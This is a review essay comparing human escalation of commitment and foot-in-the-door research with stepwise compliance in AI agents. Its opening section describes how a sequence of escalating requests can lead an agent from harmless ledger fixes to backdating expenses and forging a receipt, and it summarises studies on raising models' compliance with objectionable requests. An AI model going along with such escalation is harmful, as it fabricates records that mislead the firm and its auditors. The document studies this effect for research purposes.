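# Escalation of Commitment and Incremental Obedience in People as a Model for Stepwise Compliance in AI Agents

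## What the comparison between people and agents claims

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Several other findings about people show the same pattern, in which each step makes the next easier, until someone does what they would have refused to do if asked at the start. Language models also carry out long tasks step by step, and AI researchers have begun to ask whether the human findings apply to them too.

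The human evidence comes from three areas of research. Research on escalation of commitment, which goes back to Barry Staw's investment experiment in the 1970s, examines why people persist with something because of sunk costs, meaning money, time or effort they have already spent and cannot recover. Research on compliance covers the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people are more willing to grant a large request after granting a small one. It also includes Stanley Milgram's 1963 study, in which volunteers gave what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that 26 of the 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. Research on organisations describes the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated breaches of its own standards.

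### Agents, contexts and the order of requests

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, a program gives the model a text, carries out the action the model produces, and adds the result to the text. This text is the model's context, and it contains the instructions, the user's requests and a record of the agent's earlier actions.

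An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of requests, actions and results in one run. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents that go wrong, represents it as a growing list and treats the agent's next action as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the whole list and the user's latest request.

In ordinary use, the model's trained parameters stay fixed during a run, and notes the agent saves to a file affect it only once it reads them back into its context. Granting the first request can therefore change how the agent handles the fourth only through the text added to its context, whereas a person remembers having said yes and has a reputation to protect.

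Suppose an agent keeps the expense records of a small firm, and an employee sends it four requests in one session:

1. Correct the spelling of a restaurant's name.
2. Change the date of a taxi fare from 3 April to 2 April, because the card statement shows 2 April.
3. Change the date of a client dinner from 4 April to 28 March, so that it counts against last quarter's budget.
4. Create a receipt dated 28 March for the dinner of 4 April, since nobody can find the original.

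Correcting the spelling and the date of the taxi fare makes the records more accurate. Backdating the dinner makes them false, although the edit is almost the same as the one to the taxi fare. The receipt is fabricated evidence. Stepwise compliance is going along with a series of requests like this, in which each is a little more objectionable than the last. A breakpoint is a step that differs in kind from the one before and so gives a reason to stop. Backdating the dinner is arguably a breakpoint, but it is hard to notice because the agent has just changed another date for a good reason.

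Now suppose another employee opens a fresh session and asks only for the receipt. This is a cold request, meaning one with nothing before it, and it serves as the comparison for the same request made after earlier steps. To keep the two requests the same, the experimenter has to leave the ledger as it was after the backdating. The wording also has to mention 4 April, because the agent in the long session knows the true date and an agent that saw only the altered ledger would not.

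### The quantity at issue

Write $r_t$ for the request at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ for a history in which the agent has complied with all the earlier requests, and $\varnothing$ for no history at all. The effect of earlier compliance is then

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{comply} \mid r_t, h_{t-1}) - P(\text{comply} \mid r_t, \varnothing)$$

If the agent forges the receipt in 30 of 100 long sessions and in 10 of 100 cold ones, the estimate of $\Delta_4$ is 0.20. $\Delta_4$ is a difference between probabilities because a model's outputs vary between runs, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, so one session is weak evidence. Even with 100 sessions of each kind, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 0.11 either way.

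$\Delta_t$ need not be positive. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios, each with three harmful actions already on the record, and had them choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Under a neutral prompt, four of the strongest models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) never chose an unsafe action, so the history cannot have raised their rate of unsafe choices, at least in one-choice scenarios with the models' reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action 76% of the time, but measuring the history's effect would also require the rate for the same choice with no history. Part of the 76% was due to the order of the options rather than the history, since the rate fell to 47% when the options were shuffled.

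### Three things that can imitate the effect

The request for the receipt follows earlier text that the cold request lacks, and length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant material. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, or to roughly half its starting level according to the results section. Both are 2025 models and the padding was random tokens, so the sizes of these changes are weak evidence about a current agent in an ordinary session. Because the direction of the change differs by model, a single adjustment can't correct for length.

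The usual way to control for a prompt's length is to compare it with filler of the same length. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared a prompt that pressed agents to commit to an answer with a neutral passage that had the same number of tokens. The agents' behaviour varied 28% less with the commitment prompt than with the filler. The difference between agents given the commitment prompt and agents given neither text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which suggests that the filler itself made the agents' behaviour more variable.

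Using a filler question instead of the cold request as the baseline can therefore mislead. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives the clearest example. The door-in-the-face technique reverses the foot in the door by following a large request, which is refused, with a smaller one. Jordan's small request was for a one-name critical opinion about a class of institutions. Each of nine models received it cold, with nothing before it, as well as after refusing a larger request and after answering a harmless factual question. The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine, by 17.8 percentage points overall. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 58.8% of the time cold, 41.0% after the harmless question and 43.3% after the refusal. The technique therefore lowered Sol's compliance by 15.5 points from the cold baseline, but it seems to have raised compliance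 slightly if the harmless question is used as the baseline instead.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of a history's length from that of its content is to hold the length fixed and edit the content. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a long running-sum task, replacing the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones in chosen proportions. If accuracy still declines when the history is fully correct, the decline is due to length. They attribute any further decline as the share of errors rises to self-conditioning, their term for the influence of a model's earlier outputs in its context on its later outputs.

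Earlier requests can also be evidence that the person asking has authority. Suppose the agent starts at even odds that the employee has authority over the ledger, and that people with such authority send requests like the spelling correction and the taxi fare three times as often as people without it. After those requests, the odds are three to one. An agent that then grants a borderline request more readily is making a sound inference, as a careful human bookkeeper would. This is not escalation, though someone with bad intentions can exploit it just as well.

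An experimenter can deal with this by including the same information in the cold request, for instance a line that establishes the employee's role. It also helps to end the series on an act that no role would excuse. Changing a date can have many innocent explanations, so the example ends with a receipt whose date everyone involved knows to be false, which has hardly any.

Selection can make earlier requests seem to increase compliance when they don't, because more compliant agents are more likely to reach the late steps. Suppose a firm runs half its agent's sessions under lenient instructions and half under strict ones. The agent grants each of four requests with probability 0.9 under the lenient instructions and 0.3 under the strict ones, regardless of what it has already granted. If the fourth request, the receipt, were made without the other three, the agent would grant it in 60% of sessions.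 The agent grants all of the first three requests with probability 0.729 under the lenient instructions and 0.027 under the strict ones, so about 96% of the sessions in which it does so are lenient. It grants the receipt in 88% of those sessions overall. Someone who compared this with the 60% rate would wrongly conclude that granting the earlier requests had raised compliance by 28 percentage points.

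Economists have long faced this problem in unemployment data. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked how to tell whether unemployment itself raises the later risk or whether the same people were always more likely to lose jobs. With agents, lasting differences between runs come from pooling different models, instructions or tasks. Runs of a single model on a single task have far fewer such differences. Those that comply early differ from the others only in the text that they and their tools have produced, such as a first reply offering to adjust any record the employee likes. If that reply makes the forged receipt more likely, it does so as part of the context, so its influence belongs to the effect under study.

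Experimenters can avoid the selection problem with agents, though not with unemployed workers, because they can write an agent's history themselves. Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios do this, as does the continuation test, which places a model partway through a trajectory containing a bad action and records whether it continues or corrects course. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, which fills the context with a transcript of misaligned actions and checks whether the model carries on or confesses. Every model gets the same history, so selection can't explain the results. But the history is fabricated, and a model that can tell may react to that.

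Replaying a real run avoids the forgery. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, repeated the agents' recorded actions on a fresh machine until the screenshots, history and context matched the original. It then either let the agent continue or first asked it whether to submit or stop. Asking lowered the rate of harmful confirmations from 91.8% to 86.4% in one set of runs and from 75.9% to 64.4% in another. Both branches start from the same state, so the difference cannot come from which runs reached that point. But the design varies what happens after that point, so estimating $\Delta_t$ would still require a matching cold request.

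### How close the analogy is

A study that deals with all three problems and still finds $\Delta_t$ well above zero has shown that the same behaviour appears in agents as in people, which is the weakest form of the analogy. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. Across three models, compliance was 47% for a cold request and 83% after an easier related request. Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted, which would rule out selection. The mere presence of an earlier exchange is also unlikely to explain the increase for at least one of the models, GPT-5 mini. In Jordan's experiment, its compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5% after a harmless question, though the requests there were of a different kind. Evidence of legitimacy could still explain the increase.

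A stronger analogy requires that the same conditions raise and lower the behaviour in people and agents. Staw's participants put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the same task to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had $20 million to divide after bad news about an earlier investment. It put $4.65 million into the failing division when it had made the earlier choice itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made it. The gap is small and comes from one model, now old, but it is in the opposite direction to Staw's result, which counts against the analogy.

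The strongest claim is that the same cause produces the behaviour in people and agents. In people, a leading explanation is self-justification, the motive to defend one's earlier choice as right, to oneself or to others. Compliance rates alone cannot establish a shared cause, and Jordan concedes that the door-in-the-face study infers its mechanism only from behaviour. An experimenter would have to remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect disappears.

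If people and agents share only the behaviour, the human literature is a reason to watch agents late in a long task, and little more. If they also share the conditions that produce it, borrowing remedies would be justified. For example, if people persist because they were responsible for the earlier choice, giving the next decision to someone new should help. The same might hold for agents, or it might equally do nothing if the new agent reads the old agent's record. Only a shared cause would justify predictions about situations that nobody has yet tried on a model.

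Researchers disagree about how strong a claim on this scale the evidence supports. Meincke and colleagues call models "parahuman" because they think models have learned the human tendencies from human text and from training that rewards agreeable replies. A second view is that the earlier actions in the context are enough to explain the behavior, without any need to justify past actions or impress anyone, because a model trained to produce likely continuations will extend a record of misconduct as it would any other pattern. A third view is that the comparison is misleading, because the factors that drive escalation in people often have no effect on models or, as with o4-mini's investments, have the opposite effect.

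## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment in people

A sunk-cost effect occurs when past spending changes a decision about the future. Suppose two neighbours hold season tickets for the same theatre, and one goes to more plays only because their ticket cost more. This is a sunk-cost effect even if the plays are excellent. Escalation of commitment also requires a failing project, and in the classic studies the person who decides whether to continue the project also chose it.

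The best-known studies of escalation of commitment and sunk costs measure different things, though researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Staw kept the earlier spending the same for everyone and varied who had chosen the project and how it had turned out. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer varied how much people had paid. Either effect could exist without the other, and later evidence for Staw's is weaker.

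### Staw's investment task

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 business students to act as a finance executive in a company with falling earnings. Half studied the past results of two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and gave one of them $10 million for research and development. They wrote a short justification and put their names on every page of the case materials, which strengthened the sense that the decision was theirs. The other half read that someone else had already made the choice. When Barkett and colleagues gave the task to o4-mini, they replaced the names with a warning that the model's job depended on sound judgment.

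The story then jumped ahead five years. Half the participants in each group learned that the chosen division had started to make a profit while the other kept losing money, and half learned the opposite. Everyone then had $20 million to divide between the divisions in any way they liked. These are the average amounts, to the nearest half-million dollars, that they gave to the division that had received the first investment:

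| | Good news about that division | Bad news about that division |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made the first choice | $9 million | $13 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $8.5 million | $9.5 million |

Bad news raised the allocation by about $4 million among people who had made the first choice and by about $1 million among people who had not. Sunk cost can't explain that gap, because the company had spent the same $10 million in all four groups. Giving money to a failing division can be reasonable, since the weaker division may be the one that needs research. But it is irrational for the allocation to depend on who made the earlier choice, because that has no bearing on what the next dollar will earn. Staw attributed the gap to self-justification.

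Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only one of the four conditions, in which participants were responsible for the first choice and received bad news, and saw no escalation. Some types of participant cut the money for the division they had chosen, and others gave the two divisions similar amounts. Without the other three conditions, they could not tell whether responsibility had made a difference. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested the idea on advertising and product-design decisions and found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 people.

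Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's original text into Polish and gave it to 365 people, about one and a half times as many as Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, and who had chosen the division made no measurable difference. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result, since only 11% of participants took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

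But Białek and colleagues left out the written justification, on the grounds that Staw's hypothesis does not mention it and that writing out reasons also improves memory. The omission matters because, if people escalate to defend themselves, writing down their reasons could be what gives them a position to defend.

The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support for Staw. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. Białek and colleagues also list earlier work in which the effect appeared in simulated managerial decisions, and in German but not Chinese participants. The 1976 results alone therefore give an exaggerated picture of the effect. Responsibility sometimes increases investment in a failing project, but researchers have not yet established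 when.

### The ski trip and the theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 61 students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a weekend ski trip to Michigan and later $50 for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that the trips were on the same weekend and that it was too late to sell or return either ticket. Thirty-three students chose Michigan and 28 chose Wisconsin. If they had considered only which trip they would enjoy more, all 61 would have chosen Wisconsin.

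This question has become a standard illustration of the sunk-cost effect, but other results in the same paper weaken it. Arkes and Blumer gave it to another 181 students to test whether economics courses helped people ignore sunk costs. The courses made no difference, but only 34% of these students chose the more expensive trip, compared with 54% in the original group. In another version, the students had won both trips from a radio station and paid nothing. They again expected to prefer Wisconsin, and they learned that the Michigan trip was worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Even so, 44 of 86 (51%) chose Michigan.

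Arkes and Blumer treated that version as a test of whether the effect depends on people having spent their own money. It also serves as the control group that the original question lacked, because someone who has won both trips has no sunk cost. Compared with that group, having paid raised the share choosing Michigan by only three percentage points. Perhaps many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question told them to expect.

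The theatre experiment is better evidence because it involved real purchases and randomly assigned prices. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater paid either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer dropped six who were buying as couples and collected the colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got the $2 discount and 3.29 for those who got the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not significant.

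So the effect faded within the season, as would be expected if people gradually stop thinking about what they paid. The evidence for the first half of the season is not strong either. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the two comparisons with full price are significant only on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. People who paid $8 also went as often as those who paid $13, although their sunk costs were much smaller. That pattern would fit equally well with the idea that any discount makes a ticket feel less valuable.

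Newer experiments use effort instead of money. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better lottery. Twenty-three percent kept the worse one. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it, explained about a third of this, which leaves a substantial part to be explained by the work itself. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to continue a demanding task after a larger effort than after a smaller one, provided that continuing required further effort.

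The sunk-cost effect does not always appear either. In an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), described in Białek and colleagues' review, the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories and did the reverse in actual choices. Questionnaires may therefore overstate the effect. Even so, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) pooled 98 estimates and judged it robust, and it has appeared in real behaviour with several kinds of investment. It has a better record than Staw's responsibility effect, though the lottery result suggests that most people in a given experiment may not show it.

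### Why people persist

Psychologists have offered five main explanations, and they disagree about what should happen when someone new takes over the decision.

| Explanation | Persistence should rise with | Effect of a new decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Having made the first choice | Large |
| Prospect theory | Seeing the choice as a certain loss or a gamble to avoid it | Small, if the newcomer counts the old losses too |
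| Nearness to completion | The share of the work already done, whatever it cost | None |
| Avoiding waste | How much would seem wasted by stopping | Some, if other people's waste is easier to accept |
| Saving face | An audience that knows who made the first choice | Large |

Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Its central idea for this purpose is that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer take from the economist Richard Thaler the case of two friends with tickets for a football game, one won in a contest and one bought, who are getting ready to leave when a blizzard begins. Let $v(g)$ be the value of seeing the game, $c$ the cost of enduring the storm, $p$ the ticket price and $\bar{v}$ the value of a loss, which is negative. Suppose the contest winner is indifferent, so that $v(g) + \bar{v}(-c)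 = 0$. The friend who paid will go if

$$v(g) + \bar{v}(-(c+p)) > \bar{v}(-p)$$

Suppose a loss of $x$ dollars has a value of $-2\sqrt{x}$, and the storm is as bad as losing \$9, which gives it a value of $-6$. The winner is indifferent between going and staying home, so the game must be worth 6. The friend paid \$16 for the ticket, so staying home has a value of $-2\sqrt{16} = -8$, while going has a value of $6 - 2\sqrt{25} = -4$. The friend goes because the storm adds less misery on top of an existing loss than it would on its own.

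This explanation doesn't require loss aversion in the strict sense, which means that losses weigh more than equal gains, though people often call it that. If every value for losses were halved, along with the value of the game, the friend would still go. The explanation does require the friend to count gains and losses from the point before the purchase. Someone who had written off the $16 would be as indifferent as the winner. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that prospect theory doesn't explain why people find it so hard to write the money off.

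"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" attributes the effect to people's desire not to seem wasteful. The evidence includes students' answers to two hypothetical questions. In one, a person has two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one. In the other, the owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. When told that the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% of students would buy the press, compared with 53% when told that the money had gone to a new press.

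The printing question matters because the past purchase made people spend less. An owner who doesn't want the first press to look like a waste has a reason to refuse a second. If sunk costs simply made people keep spending on the same line of business, the owner of the new press should have been more willing to buy another.

The waste account has done fairly well in direct replications. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three scenarios from Arkes's later work and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason. But waste can't be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing. They also persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions. This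 supports a face-saving explanation, although the researchers had not predicted the result.

Nearness to completion is hard to separate from sunk cost, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually close to finished. Arkes and Blumer's best-known business question does not separate them. In it, an airline has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect, and the project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. In another version, the airline had not started the project and had to decide whether to spend its last $1 million on such a plane, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

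Arkes and Blumer worried that students might expect a $1 million plane to be inferior, so they reran the version with no earlier spending at a price of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. The higher price addresses the concern about quality, but the plane then requires $10 million of new money, ten times as much as in the version where the work is nearly done. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied money spent and progress separately and found that progress, not spending, drove the willingness to continue.

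Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, identified a different problem for the self-justification account in the design of Staw's task. People who chose a division presumably preferred it, while those who inherited the choice include some who would have chosen the other division. Suppose that after bad news, people give the chosen division $12 million if they prefer it and $7 million if they prefer its rival, no matter who made the first choice. The responsible group will average $12 million and the other group, if evenly split, will average $9.5 million. The $2.5 million difference will look like an effect of responsibility even though self-justification played no part.

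In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that preferences accounted for the whole effect. People who agreed with the first choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as people who had. Self-justification could still operate earlier, if making a choice leads people to like the option more. But the gap between the rows of Staw's table does not by itself show that people are defending their record, and a comparison that ignores preferences will overstate the role of self-justification.

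Arkes and Blumer's results also suggest that responsibility contributes to escalation but is not the main cause. When they described the airline in the third person, so that the student was no longer its president, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. That was still far above the 5% who would start the plane in the third-person version if no money had been spent on it. Wong and Kwong (2007) report in *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* that people also escalated more when they expected to regret withdrawing, beyond any effect of responsibility.

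*Cleaning up the big muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012) is a meta-analysis that sorts the causes of escalation into four groups: the project, the decision-maker's psychology, the social setting and the organisation's structure. Sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with more escalation on average. A 2018 review by Sleesman and colleagues gives more attention to context. Neither paper can settle the dispute about causes, because a meta-analysis is limited by the designs of the studies it includes, some of which may not separate responsibility from preference. Several of the failed replications also came later.

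The evidence favours several causes over one. Progress towards completion and reluctance to waste have the best direct support as explanations of why past investment matters. Prospect theory describes the pattern well but does not identify its psychological cause. Self-justification is still the most famous explanation of escalation, but it now has a serious rival in the simpler idea that people continue with a project they chose because they still think it is a good one.

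### When carrying on is right

Many people who continue after bad news are not making a mistake. Although past spending is irrelevant to the next decision, people may have learned something relevant along the way. Arkes and Blumer discuss the example of a passenger who has waited a long time for a bus and could take a cab. If buses come every 20 minutes and the passenger has waited 15, the next one should arrive within five, so the long wait is a good reason to stay. After 40 minutes, the wait is evidence that the bus has broken down.

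Ignoring sunk costs can be a reason to do more. Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity, and he calculated that raising output by 25% would add only 2% to costs, because most of the money had already been spent on the plant. Over his associates' objections, he made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe for less than their full average cost but well above the added cost of making them. If he had judged the lamps by their average cost, he would have turned down a profit.

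Waiting for information has a value too. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a new battery, and a bad test has cut the chance of success from 60% to 20%. Finishing it will cost another $4 million, and a working battery will earn $15 million. If the company has to commit the whole $4 million now, the expected result is

$$0.2 \times 15 - 4 = -1$$

in millions of dollars, so it should stop. Now suppose the first $0.5 million of that money pays for a pilot that will show whether the battery works. The company can run the pilot and spend the remaining $3.5 million only if it succeeds:

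$$-0.5 + 0.2 \times (15 - 3.5) = 1.8$$

Running the pilot is clearly right, although it looks like escalation from outside. The company has responded to bad news by putting more money into the same project, and four times out of five it will lose that money. But the $8 million already spent appears in neither calculation. A new owner who had spent nothing would pay for the same pilot, and that is the test of whether past spending is influencing the decision. The company would be escalating if the pilot failed and it found a reason to spend the $3.5 million anyway.

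A manager who abandons a project may look unreliable to colleagues, or lose a job that depends on its success, so persisting can benefit the manager while harming the firm. Experiments that score every extra dollar as an error don't account for this conflict, or for the harm of giving up too soon. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish between persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one, and they found that having made each mistake has a different effect on later escalation. A remedy that only makes people quit earlier could lead them to abandon promising projects instead.

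### What reduces escalation

The oldest remedy for escalation is to have someone who did not make the original decision decide whether to continue. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) provides field evidence from 132 California banks over nine years. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. This fits the idea that the executives who had approved the loans were slow to admit that borrowers would not repay.

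Other explanations also fit the data. A new executive gains by writing off bad loans at once, since the predecessor takes the blame and later profits look better by comparison. Problem loans may also have caused both the departures and the write-offs. Because managers were not replaced at random, the study shows that turnover and write-offs are correlated in real banks, but it does not establish why.

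Experiments give qualified support to the remedy of separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan noted that this advice rested mainly on research with students, tested it in a working organisation and found conditional support. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) returned to the question in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, and a public database of replications lists the outcome as mixed.

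One reason for the mixed record may be that the new person isn't always independent. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that people who felt psychologically connected to the original decision-maker put more money into that person's failing project, although they hadn't made the original decision. Other people's sunk costs can also influence us. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment by Olivola (2018) in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, money and effort into baking it.

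The preference account leads to more specific advice. If people persist because they believe in the project, a successor who shares the belief will persist too. Promoting the deputy who argued for the original plan would achieve little, even though the deputy never approved it. The firm would do better to choose someone who had doubts at the start or who has not yet formed a view. It also has reason to check what the new decision-maker reads before deciding, since a file written by the plan's supporters may pass on their preference.

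Another approach is to set limits before spending the money. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques, including setting a minimum target that would trigger a change of course if missed, and judging people on how they made a decision instead of on its outcome. It reported benefits from both. But when Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated the accountability test with materials as close to the original as possible, they did not obtain the effects, and they ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation.

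Setting limits in advance could plausibly curb escalation whichever explanation of it is right, because people choose the limits before they have losses to recover or a failure to explain. The battery company could decide in advance to stop if the pilot fails, and give someone outside the project the power to enforce that rule. Otherwise, the managers who want to continue are free to move the limit. Choosing the right limit matters as much as enforcing it, because a rule that ended the project at the first bad test would have prevented a pilot worth running.

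Teaching people about sunk costs seems to have less effect. In Arkes and Blumer's repeat of the ski question, one group of students had studied the concept in their textbook and lectures that semester, and their economics professor handed out the questionnaire in class. A third of them still chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as students who had never taken economics.

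## Small requests that lead to larger ones

Agreeing to a small request can make people more willing to agree to a larger one, even when they have almost nothing to lose by stopping. For example, someone who spends a few minutes answering a stranger's questions about soap may be more willing, days later, to let a group of strangers go through their cupboards. This foot-in-the-door effect differs from continued investment in a failing project, where people usually stand to lose something if they stop.

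### The soap survey and the road-safety sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the effect in *Compliance without pressure* (1966), which reports two experiments. In the first, as Dolinski (2016) recounts in *Techniques of Social Influence*, they telephoned housewives and asked to send several men into their homes to list and classify all the household products. Of the women who had not been contacted before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who, a few days earlier, had answered a few questions about the soaps they used.

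Familiarity with the caller doesn't explain the increase on its own. To test this, Freedman and Fraser had a third group agree to answer the soap questions but did not ask them, and they told a fourth group only that the organisation existed. In these groups 33% and 28% agreed to the visit, neither reliably more than in the cold group. It is less clear whether people have to carry out the small request or only agree to it, because with 36 women in each group, the gap between those who answered the questions (53%) and those who only agreed to answer them (33%) is not statistically significant.

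In the second experiment, the large request was to put up a big billboard in the front yard asking drivers to take care. Only 17% of people agreed when they received it cold. Two weeks earlier, the experimenters had asked four other groups either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, on the subject of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. A different person then made the large request and gave no hint of any connection with the first. These are the shares that agreed to the billboard:

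| First request | About safe driving | About keeping California beautiful |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small sign | 76% | 48% |
| Sign a petition | 48% | 47% |

The effect was largest when the two requests matched in both topic and kind of action. Matching in only one produced no more agreement than matching in neither. Even a petition about the beauty of California, which matched in neither, almost tripled agreement to a billboard about driving. The percentages are rough because each group had 19 to 25 people.

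According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, Freedman and Fraser included people in the results whether or not they had agreed to the small request. This avoids selection bias, because dropping those who refused would have left the groups that received the small request with a larger share of people who tend to agree to any request.

### How large the effect is

Later studies found a much weaker effect. James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon (1984) pooled them in *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* and found that, under the best conditions, receiving the small request first had a correlation of 0.17 with agreeing to the large one. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, 22% accepted the household visit without a smaller request first. A correlation of 0.17 would raise that to about 38%, an increase of 16 percentage points. Freedman and Fraser found an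 increase of 31 points, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. The best condition of their second experiment gives a correlation of about 0.59.

A meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues (1983) covered more studies than William DeJong's earlier one and found the evidence less conclusive than DeJong had thought. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the literature and argued that a small request sets off several psychological processes at once. Some raise compliance and others lower it, so the technique can work in one study and fail in the next. The average effect is small and depends on the conditions.

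Chance also contributes to the mixed results. If the true effect is a rise from 22% to 38%, a study with 36 people per group will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that it worked only in Ukraine in 2003 and in neither country in 2013, and that compliance fell over the decade. It adds that nobody has matched the size of the 1966 effect. There seems to be no preregistered replication of either 1966 experiment. This matters because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. The reverse technique, door-in-the-face, has replicated better. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* describes a close match to the original result with 410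 people in Cologne.

### What people might infer from saying yes

Freedman and Fraser thought that people who grant a small request come to see themselves differently. Daryl Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an observer would. Someone who signs a petition without pressure or payment sees no outside reason for having signed, so they conclude that they are the kind of person who supports good causes. A later request to display a billboard fits that view of themselves.

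If self-perception explains the effect, an obvious outside reason for the first act should weaken it. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) asked people for a five-minute telephone conversation about pedestrian safety, offering some of them $1.50, and two days later asked for a 25-minute interview. Agreement to the interview was 45% among people who got only that request, 64% among those who had talked without an offer of payment and 33% among those offered payment. The result fits self-perception, but people who have been offered $1.50 for five minutes may also think 25 unpaid minutes is a poor deal.

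An experiment by Seymour Uranowitz (1975) avoids that problem because the helpers were not paid. A man in a supermarket asked women to watch his shopping bag while he looked for either a lost wallet, which is a good reason to need help, or a lost dollar bill, which is a weak one. Soon afterwards, another experimenter dropped a parcel. Of the women who had helped with the dollar, 80% told her about it, compared with 45% of those who had helped with the wallet and 35% of those who had not been asked for help.

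Eisenberg, Cialdini, McCreath and Shell (1987) tested children, reasoning that those under seven can't yet draw lasting conclusions about themselves from what they have done. They asked children to give up one of six prize coupons for poor children, and a day or two later offered them a choice between playing with toys and sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request clearly affected the choices of ten- and eleven-year-olds but not those of five- and six-year-olds. Dolinski objects that young children may be equally unable to change their general view of helping, so the result doesn't establish self-perception as the explanation.

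The strongest evidence against the self-image explanation comes from Gorassini and Olson (1995), who measured self-image and compliance in the same people. Students helped to prepare an experiment, rated how altruistic they were, and then decided whether to volunteer for a long study. Those who had helped rated themselves as more altruistic than a control group did, and volunteered more often. But the students whose self-image had changed were not the ones who volunteered more, which they should have been if a new self-image caused the compliance.

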